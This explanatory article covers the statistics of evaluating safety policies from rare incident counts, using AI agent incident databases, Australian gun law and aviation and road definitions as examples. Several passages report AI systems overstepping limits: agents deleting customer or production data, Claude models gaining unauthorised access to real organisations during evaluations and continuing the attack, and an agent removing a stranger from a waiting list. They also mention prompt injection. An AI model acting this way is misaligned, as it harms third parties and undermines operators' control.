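# Evaluating safety policies from rare incident records: base rates, definitions and confounding

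## What a fall in recorded incidents is supposed to show

The simplest way for an organisation to check whether a safety policy worked is to count the incidents recorded over equal periods before and after adopting it, and see whether the number fell. The method is familiar from road safety and medicine, and people now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. But serious incidents tend to be rare, so the two counts are often small, and many things besides the policy can change them.

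The running example is an invented operator whose AI agents maintain databases for business customers. Over six months, its staff record 6 incidents in which an agent changed or deleted customer data without authorisation. The operator then adds a safeguard that requires a person to approve certain actions before an agent takes them. Over the next six months, staff record 2 incidents. The operator would like to conclude from these two recorded counts, both small enough for chance to matter, that the safeguard cut the true rate of such incidents by two thirds.

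OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a real event of this kind, in which a coding agent misread a routine task at a rental management platform and caused a 30-hour outage.

An incident is an event that meets the case definition, a written rule for which events count and how to tell one event from several. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, here the number of tasks the agents ran. The base rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure before the policy. If the agents ran 10,000 tasks in each half-year, the recorded rates are 0.6 and 0.2 incidents per 1,000 tasks. The rate ratio, which is the later rate divided by the earlier one, is then one third. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

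The counterfactual is the incident rate that the later period would have had without the policy. Nobody observes this rate, so a before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period's rate instead and assumes that the two are close.

### Five factors in one number

A recorded count is the end of a chain, and each link can be written as a factor:

**expected recorded count = exposure × true rate per unit of exposure × share of events that meet the case definition × share of those detected × share of those reported by the date of counting**

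The true rate here covers every unwanted change to customer data, whether or not anybody notices it or the definition includes it. In the operator's first half-year, say, the agents ran 10,000 tasks and made 2 unwanted changes per 1,000, which gives 20 events. The case definition leaves out changes that the system reversed within minutes, and 60% of events remain, or 12. Staff detect three quarters of those, or 9. By the day somebody compiles the count, two thirds of the 9 have reached the register. That makes 6. (The true base rate under this definition is 1.2 per 1,000 tasks, twice the recorded one.)

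The table sets that first half-year beside three invented versions of the second.

| | Before | After: safeguard works, all else equal | After: agents no safer, all else slips | After: agents twice as safe, use triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Unwanted changes per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| Share meeting the definition | 60% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
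| Share detected | 75% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Share reported by the count date | 67% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Expected recorded count | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 9 |

If the safeguard works and nothing else changes, the expected count is 2. It is 2.2 if agents are as error-prone as before but customers give them a fifth less work, the definition of an incident is tighter, staff catch fewer events and more reports are still in the queue. None of these changes is large, and an operator who recorded 2 incidents could not tell which situation produced them. If agents become twice as safe but customers triple their use, the count rises to 9 and the safeguard appears to have failed.

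The ratio of the later expected count to the earlier one is the product of five ratios, one for each factor in the identity. A before-and-after comparison of raw counts measures this whole product, so attributing the result to the policy is correct only if the ratios for exposure, definition, detection and reporting all equal 1 or cancel out.

There is a decent argument that the proportional fall in recorded incidents is often close to the fall in actual incidents. A register that misses three quarters of all incidents in both periods still gives the right ratio, because the missing share cancels out. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) prefer trends to absolute numbers because stable biases cancel between periods, provided the way of measuring stays fixed. An incomplete register therefore undermines the operator's claim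 only if the share of incidents it misses changes, and a new safety policy is likely to change it. An approval step has a person review actions that no one used to look at, which may raise the share of incidents detected. It may also slow the agents down so that they run fewer tasks.

Even a correct ratio of the true rates before and after a safeguard doesn't show what the rate would have been without it. If the rate fell from 2 to 0.67 events per 1,000 tasks, but the operator also moved to a better model in the same month that alone would have lowered the rate to 1, then the safeguard removed only a third of the remaining events. Attributing the whole fall to the safeguard would put its effect at two thirds.

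Mengesha and colleagues describe a real case in which total harm rose while harm per use fell. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with US users who were seeking support. The estimate rose from 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, a rate ratio of about 0.55. Someone who saw only the totals would have had no reason to consider that use had grown while harm per use fell. The inputs are rough, however, because the estimate extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Once the researchers allowed for errors of a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, their model put only 58.6% of its weight on that explanation.

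### Who relies on the counts

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list several uses for incident reports, including evaluating safety mitigations and estimating risks for insurance policies. Regulators have the first use in mind when they ask whether a rule has had any effect. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that an intervention may have succeeded if a harm's rate per use stops rising and starts to fall, though they concede that current data would be hard to match to the period any particular policy covers.

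Insurers need an incident rate before they can set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with the growth of AI use. It notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, which can make incidents appear to follow usage even where they do not, and that companies that spend more on detection find more violations. As agents become routine, individual failures may also get less coverage, and the paper suggests that this underreporting outweighs the other two effects.

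Developers have an interest in showing improvement. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, tells company lawyers that their technologies are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the most effective way to measure and support that claim (McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). This is the running example's conclusion applied to a whole industry, and it holds only under the same conditions.

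Journalists mostly report rises. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. He also quoted Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database behind those figures, who attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Explaining a rise requires the same five factors as explaining a fall, and if media scrutiny can raise the count, a loss of press interest can lower it.

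### How the AI records fill

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor began work on in 2018, collects news coverage. Members of the public submit reports, and editors merge reports of the same event into a single entry. An event appears only if a journalist covers it and someone submits the article, and Atherton told Booth that many events fail at one step or the other. The database runs a leaderboard of submitters to widen its coverage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), so a few busy volunteers can change the share of events that reach it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups entries by when editors added them, so an event from one quarter can easily appear in the next quarter's batch.

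The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws on news reports, but it uses software instead of the editors used by the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same occurrence into events, and passes on the events with AI-related tags. Language models then sort these into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated events. Another model compares each new entry with similar older ones and merges those that match. The software collects articles for four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. This process replaced an older classifier in November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The methodology gives the number of new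 entries per day as about 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

Such entries can far outnumber separate harmful events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their self-harm study and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about chatbot behaviour, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

The OECD treats its own data with some caution. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives. According to the monitor's website, incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news (OECD). The denominator of that share is the volume of AI news, not the amount of AI use.

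Some newer incident databases cover only agents, or nearly so. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe one in *The Agent Incident Registry*, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation. The registry is careful work, but it cannot supply the operator's missing factors. Only 184 of the records involve actual harm. Vulnerabilities disclosed or attacks demonstrated by researchers account for 285 records, and only 5 of those harmed anyone.

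One website is the leading source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. If that site stopped publishing, fewer new records would come in, but agents would be no safer. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry does not support estimates of failure rates or of how well controls work. Enkrypt AI, which hosts the registry, warns users on its public page, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." The page lists regulators, insurers and journalists among the intended users.

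The Loss of Control Observatory uses a different source, posts on the social network X in which people describe AI systems that appear to deceive them or act against their instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, runs it with government funding. In one case, a personal agent removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice the June figure, and more than 1,600 so far in the year. An earlier study of posts on X found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 and, as Common Dreams reported, an almost fivefold increase over that period. An incident is counted only if somebody notices the behaviour, recognises it as significant and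 posts about it, and most of those who did so this year were software developers at work. The count would therefore rise if more developers used agents or posted about them, even if the agents themselves had not changed.

The records also affect one another. When the press covered the Observatory's July figure of 300 incidents, the OECD monitor's software logged the story as a single new incident, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

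Companies' own logs are the closest match to the records held by the operator in the example, and they are the only records likely to include exposure as well. AI providers run automated classifiers over inputs and outputs and review stored logs for failures that the classifiers missed. These systems still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders rarely see the logs because, as McGregor explains, a company that writes down the harms its product caused may have to hand the document to the other side in a lawsuit. Many firms therefore keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

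Legal duties to report could fill part of the gap, but so far they are narrow. The EU AI Act provides for serious-incident reports from providers and deployers of high-risk systems and from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a handful of frontier developers and the most serious events. Mengesha and colleagues write that none of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports, and that they knew of no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. These authorities would probably not hear of the operator's 6 deletions, or of its 2. Unless a customer complained in public, the only record of the deletions would be the operator's own.

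## How much chance alone can move a small count

Suppose the operator's safeguard did nothing, and its agents cause an average of 4 recorded incidents every half-year, before and after. Staff still wouldn't record exactly 4 each time. The standard model of this scatter is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently and at a constant average rate:

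**P(k incidents) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!**

Here λ is the expected count, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The model fits the operator's situation fairly well, since 10,000 tasks that each carry the same small, independent chance of an incident produce almost exactly this spread of totals. With an expected count of 4, staff would record 6 or more incidents in about 21% of half-years and 2 or fewer in about 24%. Both of the operator's counts would therefore be ordinary even if the agents' safety never changed.

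The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, or a tenth of the mean, while a count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, or half the mean.

The same reasoning also gives a range of expected counts that could plausibly have produced a recorded count. If the expected count were at the lower end of the exact 95% interval, a count at least as high as the recorded one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true at the upper end for a count at least as low. The interval is 2.2 to 13.1 for a recorded count of 6, and 0.2 to 7.2 for a recorded count of 2.

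### Testing 6 against 2

The operator doesn't know the true expected count, but the test doesn't need it. If the rate stayed the same and the agents ran equally many tasks in each half-year, then each of the 8 incidents was as likely to fall in the later half-year as in the earlier one. Given 8 incidents in all, the later count behaves like the number of heads in 8 tosses of a fair coin. (With unequal exposure, the coin is biased: the chance of "later" is the later period's share of all tasks.)

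Eight tosses can come out in 256 equally likely ways, and 37 of them have two heads or fewer. The probability of 2 or fewer later incidents is therefore 37/256, or 14.5%. A rise from 2 to 6 would have been just as surprising, so the usual two-sided test doubles this probability to give a p-value of about 0.29. If a safeguard had no effect, a change at least this lopsided would still follow it more than a quarter of the time. Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

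The interval for the rate ratio is more informative than the p-value of 0.29. With 2 of 8 incidents in the later half-year, the exact 95% interval for that period's true share of incidents runs from about 3% to 65%. Dividing each limit by one minus itself gives rate ratios of about 0.03 and 1.9. The operator's best estimate is still a cut of two thirds, but its records are compatible with anything from a cut of 97% to a rise of almost 90%. The p-value doesn't show that the safeguard failed, nor does it mean that the safeguard has a 29% chance of being useless.

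Even a fall to zero may not pass the test. If 5 incidents precede the safeguard and none follow, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625. A fall from 6 to 0 gives 0.03 and passes. An operator with five or fewer incidents in the earlier period therefore can't reach the 5% level over equal exposure, even with a perfect safeguard. Falls from 8 to 1 and from 10 to 2 pass, but falls from 7 to 1 and from 9 to 2 narrowly miss.

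The 5% level is only a convention, and an operator deciding whether to keep a cheap approval step may not care much about it. A more useful question is how far the counts should change its mind. The likelihood ratio answers this by comparing how probable the same data are under two hypotheses. If the safeguard halved the rate, each incident had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period. The ratio for "the rate halved" against "no change" is then

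**(1/3)² × (2/3)⁶ ÷ (1/2)⁸ ≈ 2.5**

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Someone who considers only these two possibilities and thinks them equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. A sceptic who starts at 20% ends at 38%. The best-fitting hypothesis, a cut of exactly two thirds, raises the ratio only to about 2.8. A cut of 90% gives a ratio of 1.2, because a safeguard that good would usually have left fewer than 2 incidents.

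So the operator has learned something. If it already had good reason to expect the approval step to work, say because people had rejected several dangerous actions in testing, it can reasonably be slightly more confident now. But most of its confidence would come from the testing.

### How many incidents a useful test needs

Before adopting a safeguard, the operator could have asked how likely its comparison was to detect a real improvement. Statisticians call this probability the test's power, and 80% is a common target. If the true expected count fell from 6 to 3, the exact test would detect the drop only about 9% of the time.

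Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. At counts this small, a fall is significant only if the observed drop is much larger than a halving, such as from 8 to 1 or from 6 to 0. If many operators adopted the same safeguard and only those with significant results published them, readers would get the impression that it nearly eliminated incidents.

A handy approximation shows what adequate power requires. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the mean, unless the mean is very small. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To reach the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. To exceed that threshold four times in five, the true difference has to sit another 0.84 standard deviations above it, for a total of 2.8 × 0.71, or 1.98. If r is the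 true rate ratio and exposure is equal in the two periods, then

**expected incidents before = 1.98² ÷ (1 − √r)²**

If incidents halve, r is 0.5 and the formula gives about 46 incidents before and 23 after. The table also shows other effect sizes and how long the operator would need at its old rate of 12 recorded incidents a year.

| True cut in the rate | Expected incidents before | Expected incidents after | Years of records needed on each side |
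|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 352 | 282 | 29 |
| 30% | 147 | 103 | 12 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The last row slightly understates the number of incidents needed, because the approximation is poor for tiny counts. To detect a 90% cut with 80% power, the exact test needs about 11 expected incidents before and 1.1 after, or eleven months of records on each side. To detect a halving, it needs a few more than 46 expected incidents before.

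A longer history has limited value. Even if the operator knew its old rate perfectly, it would need a later period long enough for about 23 incidents at that rate, which is nearly two years. Few AI developers keep the same model and tools for two years, and the other factors that affect the count are unlikely to stay constant either.

Gun policy researchers face a similar problem. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* notes that studies of US state laws have limited statistical power because there are only 50 states to compare, and that studying rare outcomes such as mass shootings reduces it further.

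### When nothing has happened

A count of zero can occur by chance even when the true rate is above zero. Under the Poisson formula, the probability of no incidents when λ are expected is e^(−λ), which drops to 5% when λ reaches 3.0. After a record with no incidents, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the expected number over that much exposure is below about 3. Dividing 3 by the exposure gives the upper limit on the rate. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. For example, if 100 patients have an operation and none dies of it, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

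If the operator had recorded no incidents in its second 10,000 tasks, the rule would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the new rate, or 0.3 per 1,000. That is half the old recorded rate of 0.6. But this comparison treats the old rate as exact, when it is quite uncertain because it is based on only 6 incidents.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Driverless cars twice as safe as human drivers would still cause an expected 1.5 deaths over that distance, and would have only a 22% chance of completing it without one.

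### Six runs or three incidents

All of this assumes that incidents occur independently, unlike those the AI developer Anthropic found in a review of its own records. Anthropic began looking after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have obtained internet access. The models' task was to find hidden information on simulated computers. In 6 of the runs, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake.

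Anthropic groups the 6 runs into 3 incidents because 4 of the runs hit the same organisation. Both counts are correct, but they give quite different intervals.

| Unit counted | Number found | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Affected runs | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |

The upper limit is about six times the lower one for runs and about fourteen times the lower one for incidents. The extra precision from counting runs is false, because the four grouped runs were attempts at the same exercise by the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise used a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Once one run had gone wrong this way, others were far more likely to do so. The second, third and fourth runs therefore added much less information than three unrelated events would have.

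Statisticians call the result overdispersion, meaning more variation than the Poisson distribution allows. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that clusters arrive at random and vary in size. The variance of the total is then roughly the sum of the squared cluster sizes, here 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, compared with 6 under the Poisson model. Dividing 18 by 6 gives an overdispersion factor of 3, so the 6 runs carry about as much information as 2 independent ones. This estimate is very rough because it uses only three clusters. With more data, analysts often replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean.

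Clustering also weakens before-and-after comparisons. If a factor of 3 applied to the operator's incidents, the operator would need about 138 expected incidents before the safeguard to detect a halving, compared with 46 if the incidents were independent. Or suppose 4 of its 6 deletions came from one faulty instruction that several agents followed in the same week. The operator would then be comparing 3 separate events with 2, which is the most even split possible for five events.

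Even 3 may overstate the number of independent events in Anthropic's review. The same outside partner built all the affected test environments, and the same misunderstanding about internet access was behind them all. If correcting that error prevents all such incidents, the next 141,006 runs could easily produce none, even if the models are no more careful. If a similar error occurs in an exercise that the company runs thousands of times, the count could rise sharply. The Poisson interval doesn't account for either possibility, because it assumes that conditions stay the same.

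In an update that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which took the totals to 4 incidents and 7 runs. This raised the incident count by a third, though 4 is well within the statistical uncertainty around a count of 3. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Dividing 4 by 481 million would give a far lower rate than the July figures, but only because the wider search included many kinds of activity with little or no opportunity for such an incident.

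Anthropic's comparison of the models rested on even less data. In July the company noted that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic called this consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned against reading much into three cases. Researchers later restarted that model from various points in its transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new attempts. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been lucky.

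Repeated simulations can make up for the shortage of real incidents. When researchers recreated one of the scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A few dozen attempts are enough to detect a difference that large reliably. A bigger concern than chance is that, as Anthropic acknowledges, the difference may not carry over to real systems.

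Disclosures from different companies can also cluster. OpenAI's and Anthropic's came nine days apart, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern. The two weren't independent either, because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had published. A chart of disclosures by month would show a burst in July 2026, even though the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January.

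### Australian mass shootings

A small count can still be strong evidence if the change is large enough and the record long enough. The best-known example is the number of mass shootings in Australia before and after 1996. In April of that year, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Federal and state governments then agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, register all guns and buy back the banned ones. According to Medical Xpress' *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018), owners handed in more than a million firearms to be destroyed, perhaps a third of the private stock.

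Chapman, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Fatal firearm incidents before and after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement*, tested whether chance could explain the low number of shootings after the agreement. They counted shootings in which at least five people died, excluding the gunman, and found 13 in the 210 months up to the agreement and none in the next 260. A 2019 statistical blog post on freerangestats.info, *Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping*, reproduces their calculation step by step. If the rate had never changed, about 5.8 of the 13 shootings would be expected before the agreement and 7.2 after. The observed counts are about 35,000 times as probable under the best-fitting pair of separate rates as under one constant rate. A standard approximation converts this likelihood ratio into a p-value of 0.0000047, which the press reported as "one in 200,000".

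That number depends on which other outcomes the method treats as equally extreme. The researchers' simulations gave 0.0000069, while the coin-tossing test that gave 0.29 for the operator, adjusted for the unequal periods, gives about 0.00006, or one in 18,000. The number is the probability of so extreme a result if the rate had stayed constant. Medical Xpress incorrectly described it as the odds that the absence was due to chance. The evidence against a constant rate is still strong. The likelihood ratio for a simple halving over a constant rate is about 67, compared with 2.5 for the operator, and for a 90% cut it is nearly 8,000.

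The result also holds up under less favourable assumptions. Chapman and colleagues added a hypothetical extra shooting to the later period, and the p-value in the blog's simulation stayed at around 0.0002. They also looked for clustering, since one shooting might inspire another. The most suspicious window they found was in 1987, when four of the 13 shootings took place within seven months. After allowing for the number of windows searched, they got a p-value of 0.095. Thirteen events are too few to rule out clustering, but treating the four shootings of 1987 as one event still gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for the fall. Port Arthur prompted the law, so it almost had to fall in the earlier period, and removing it gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

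Later that year an extra shooting did occur, when a man killed six members of his family at Osmington in Western Australia. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, as SAN's *Australia has strict gun laws* reported. Chapman (2026), in *Decent law abiding shooters pose no public risk oh wait*, compared these two attacks with the 16 that the earlier trend would have produced, but 16 was the projection to early 2018. Continuing the trend to January 2026 gives about 22. With 13 shootings in 210 months and 2 in the next 354, the rate ratio is about 0.09, with an exact 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.40. If the case definition is sensible, it is hard to avoid concluding that the rate is at least 60% lower than before 1996.

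The American criminologist Gary Kleck proposed a different definition of a mass shooting and argued that some of the 13 were "sprees", because the gunman moved from place to place. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years* (2018), by the team behind the original Australian study, disputes this. The count also depends on how many deaths are required. If four are enough, the long absence ended in 2014, when a farmer shot his wife and three children (listed in AP's *Mass shootings are rare in Australia*), and the four killings in Darwin in 2019 also count (described in The Conversation's *As Australia reels from the Bondi attack*). SAN gives a tally of 12 before the law and 4 since. If those cover the same two periods, the p-value is about 0.005. The fall is smaller on that count, but chance is still a poor explanation for it.

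### Whether the law changed the rate

Samara McPhedran, an Australian researcher, raised a better objection in a comment quoted by Medical Xpress. She suggested that the long gap "may simply reflect a return to a more 'normal' state of affairs", like the years before 1987. Her explanation doesn't require a constant rate, so the one in 200,000 figure doesn't apply to it.

The shooting dates in the blog's code allow a rough check. Only 2 of the 13 shootings occurred in the eight years from 1979 to 1986, and the other 11 occurred in the following nine and a half. Comparing the early years with the period after the law, 2 shootings in 96 months against none in 260, gives a p-value of about 0.15. Including Osmington and Bondi changes the later count to 2 in 354 months and raises the p-value to about 0.4. These counts don't distinguish the shooting rate after the law from the rate before 1987.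 Chapman's clustering test couldn't settle whether McPhedran's proposed cluster was real, because the test's longest window was 18 months and the cluster lasted almost a decade.

McPhedran could see the data when she picked 1987 as the dividing line, which weakens her account too. Even without allowing for that choice, the difference between 2 and 11 is only just significant at the 5% level. The underlying rate may really have risen in that decade, or the bad years may have clustered by chance, as they can at a constant Poisson rate, and look like a distinct episode only in hindsight.

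Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker also compared Australia with New Zealand, which had not banned the same weapons. WiSH's *Mass Shootings* (2011), a press release from a women's shooting and hunting organisation that McPhedran chaired, says that neither country had had a mass shooting in over 14 years. Both had seen a cluster in the late 1980s to mid-1990s, when unemployment was high, and their economies then grew for a decade. McPhedran argued that the ban couldn't explain the absence of mass shootings in Australia, because New Zealand had none either and no such ban. She suggested that economic conditions might explain it.

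Chapman's calculation lacks a comparison country. McPhedran's paper uses New Zealand, but New Zealand is small. Gun Watch's *Gun Confiscation in Australia Not Shown to Reduce Mass Shootings* (2013), a blog post by an opponent of gun restrictions, gives the paper's counts since 1980 as 12 mass shootings for Australia and 4 for New Zealand. If New Zealand's rate had never changed, there was about a 9% chance that all 4 would fall in the first 17 of those 31 years, for a two-sided p-value of 0.18. Even this makes the gap look more surprising than it was, because the quiet period was defined as starting just after the last shooting. McPhedran was right that mass shootings are too rare for easy conclusions, but this problem affects her own comparison far more than the Australian record. New Zealand's 14 quiet years could have been luck, in which case they are weak evidence of what would have happened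 in Australia without the ban.

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. *The Christchurch mosque shooting, the media, and subsequent gun control reform* (Every-Palmer, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) describes New Zealand's gun laws at the time as comparatively lax. The government tightened them afterwards. One attack changes a count of this size very little. Supporters of the Australian law could now point out that New Zealand's run without mass shootings had ended, but Australia's own run had already ended at Osmington the year before.

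Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the wider research in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They report that homicides, suicides and mass shootings were less common after the agreement, but that such incidents were already declining before 1996. They judge the strongest evidence to be consistent with the law having reduced mass shootings. The shooting counts alone can't establish this, because 13 and 2 would be equally improbable under a constant rate whether the ban or a stronger economy caused the drop.

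## How a changed definition changes the count

Australia's long gap without a mass shooting ended in 2018 if the definition requires five deaths, but in 2014 if it requires only four. Researchers couldn't settle which threshold is right by collecting more data, but either works for a before-and-after comparison if they apply it to both periods. If the definition changes between the periods, that can easily change the count more than the safety policy does.

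The operator in the running example could change its definition of an incident in four ways. Staff could raise the severity threshold, so that a deletion counts only if it lasted an hour instead of a few minutes. They could narrow the scope by leaving out test databases, or deletions that an agent attempted but didn't complete. They could change the rule for attributing events, and start blaming the customer whenever the customer's instructions were vague. Or they could change the unit, so that an agent that damages three customers' data in one task has caused three incidents instead of one, or one instead of three.

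### Runway incursions and automated cars

Until October 2007, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called an event on a runway an incursion only if it created a collision hazard or brought something too close to an aircraft taking off or landing. Staff logged milder events separately as "surface incidents". That October, at the start of fiscal 2008, the agency adopted the international definition, which counts any aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly present on the protected area of a runway, so the count now included a plane that rolled past the stop line at an empty airport.

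The FAA counted 370 runway incursions in fiscal 2007 under its old definition and 1,009 in fiscal 2008 under a new one, an increase by a factor of 2.73. When the agency recounted fiscal 2007 under the new definition, it got 891. The change in definition therefore raised the count by a factor of 2.41, and the remaining increase was 13%. Chance would not usually produce a 13% increase in counts this large, but some of it may have come from controllers reporting more readily after learning the broader definition.

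The most serious incursions, in which a collision was narrowly avoided or was a significant possibility, went from 24 to 25. A count restricted to severe events is often more stable when a definition changes, because most disagreement over what to count concerns mild events. But the smaller count makes a policy's effect harder to detect. With 24 serious incursions a year, the FAA would need records from about two years before a policy and two years after it to detect a halving reliably.

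The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, changed a definition in the opposite direction. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes of driverless vehicles, and of ordinary cars in which a driver-assistance system was steering and controlling speed shortly before the crash. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 removed two groups of crashes:

- Crashes with driver assistance no longer qualified merely because a vehicle needed a tow truck. Somebody had to die or go to hospital, an airbag had to deploy, or the car had to hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
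- Minor crashes of driverless vehicles no longer qualified if they caused property damage of $1,000 or less and met none of the more serious criteria.

A manufacturer whose cars crashed just as often after June 2025 as before could therefore have reported fewer crashes. Anyone who used the raw reports to evaluate a safety measure introduced that summer would wrongly credit it for the absence of tow-away crashes that no longer had to be reported.

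Both of these changes happened on known dates, but a definition can also change gradually. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions, while the database's own editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows over time. This is reasonable for a new subject, but when a definition changes a little with each hard case, the series has no single break that an analyst can correct for. A single dated change, like the OECD monitor's in November 2024, is much easier to correct for.

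### Three official definitions and one deleted database

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for a "critical safety incident". Tampering with a frontier model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of the model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where "catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. It counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows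 a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit deception.

The newest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, dated 16 October 2026. (The US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI since President Trump ordered the change.) The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator placed on the task or the operator's means of oversight, whether or not harm results. According to the National Law Review, a "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

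"Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an attacker. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or file and the agent obeys it. By contrast, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, and its examples include a prompt-injected agent that leaks private data.

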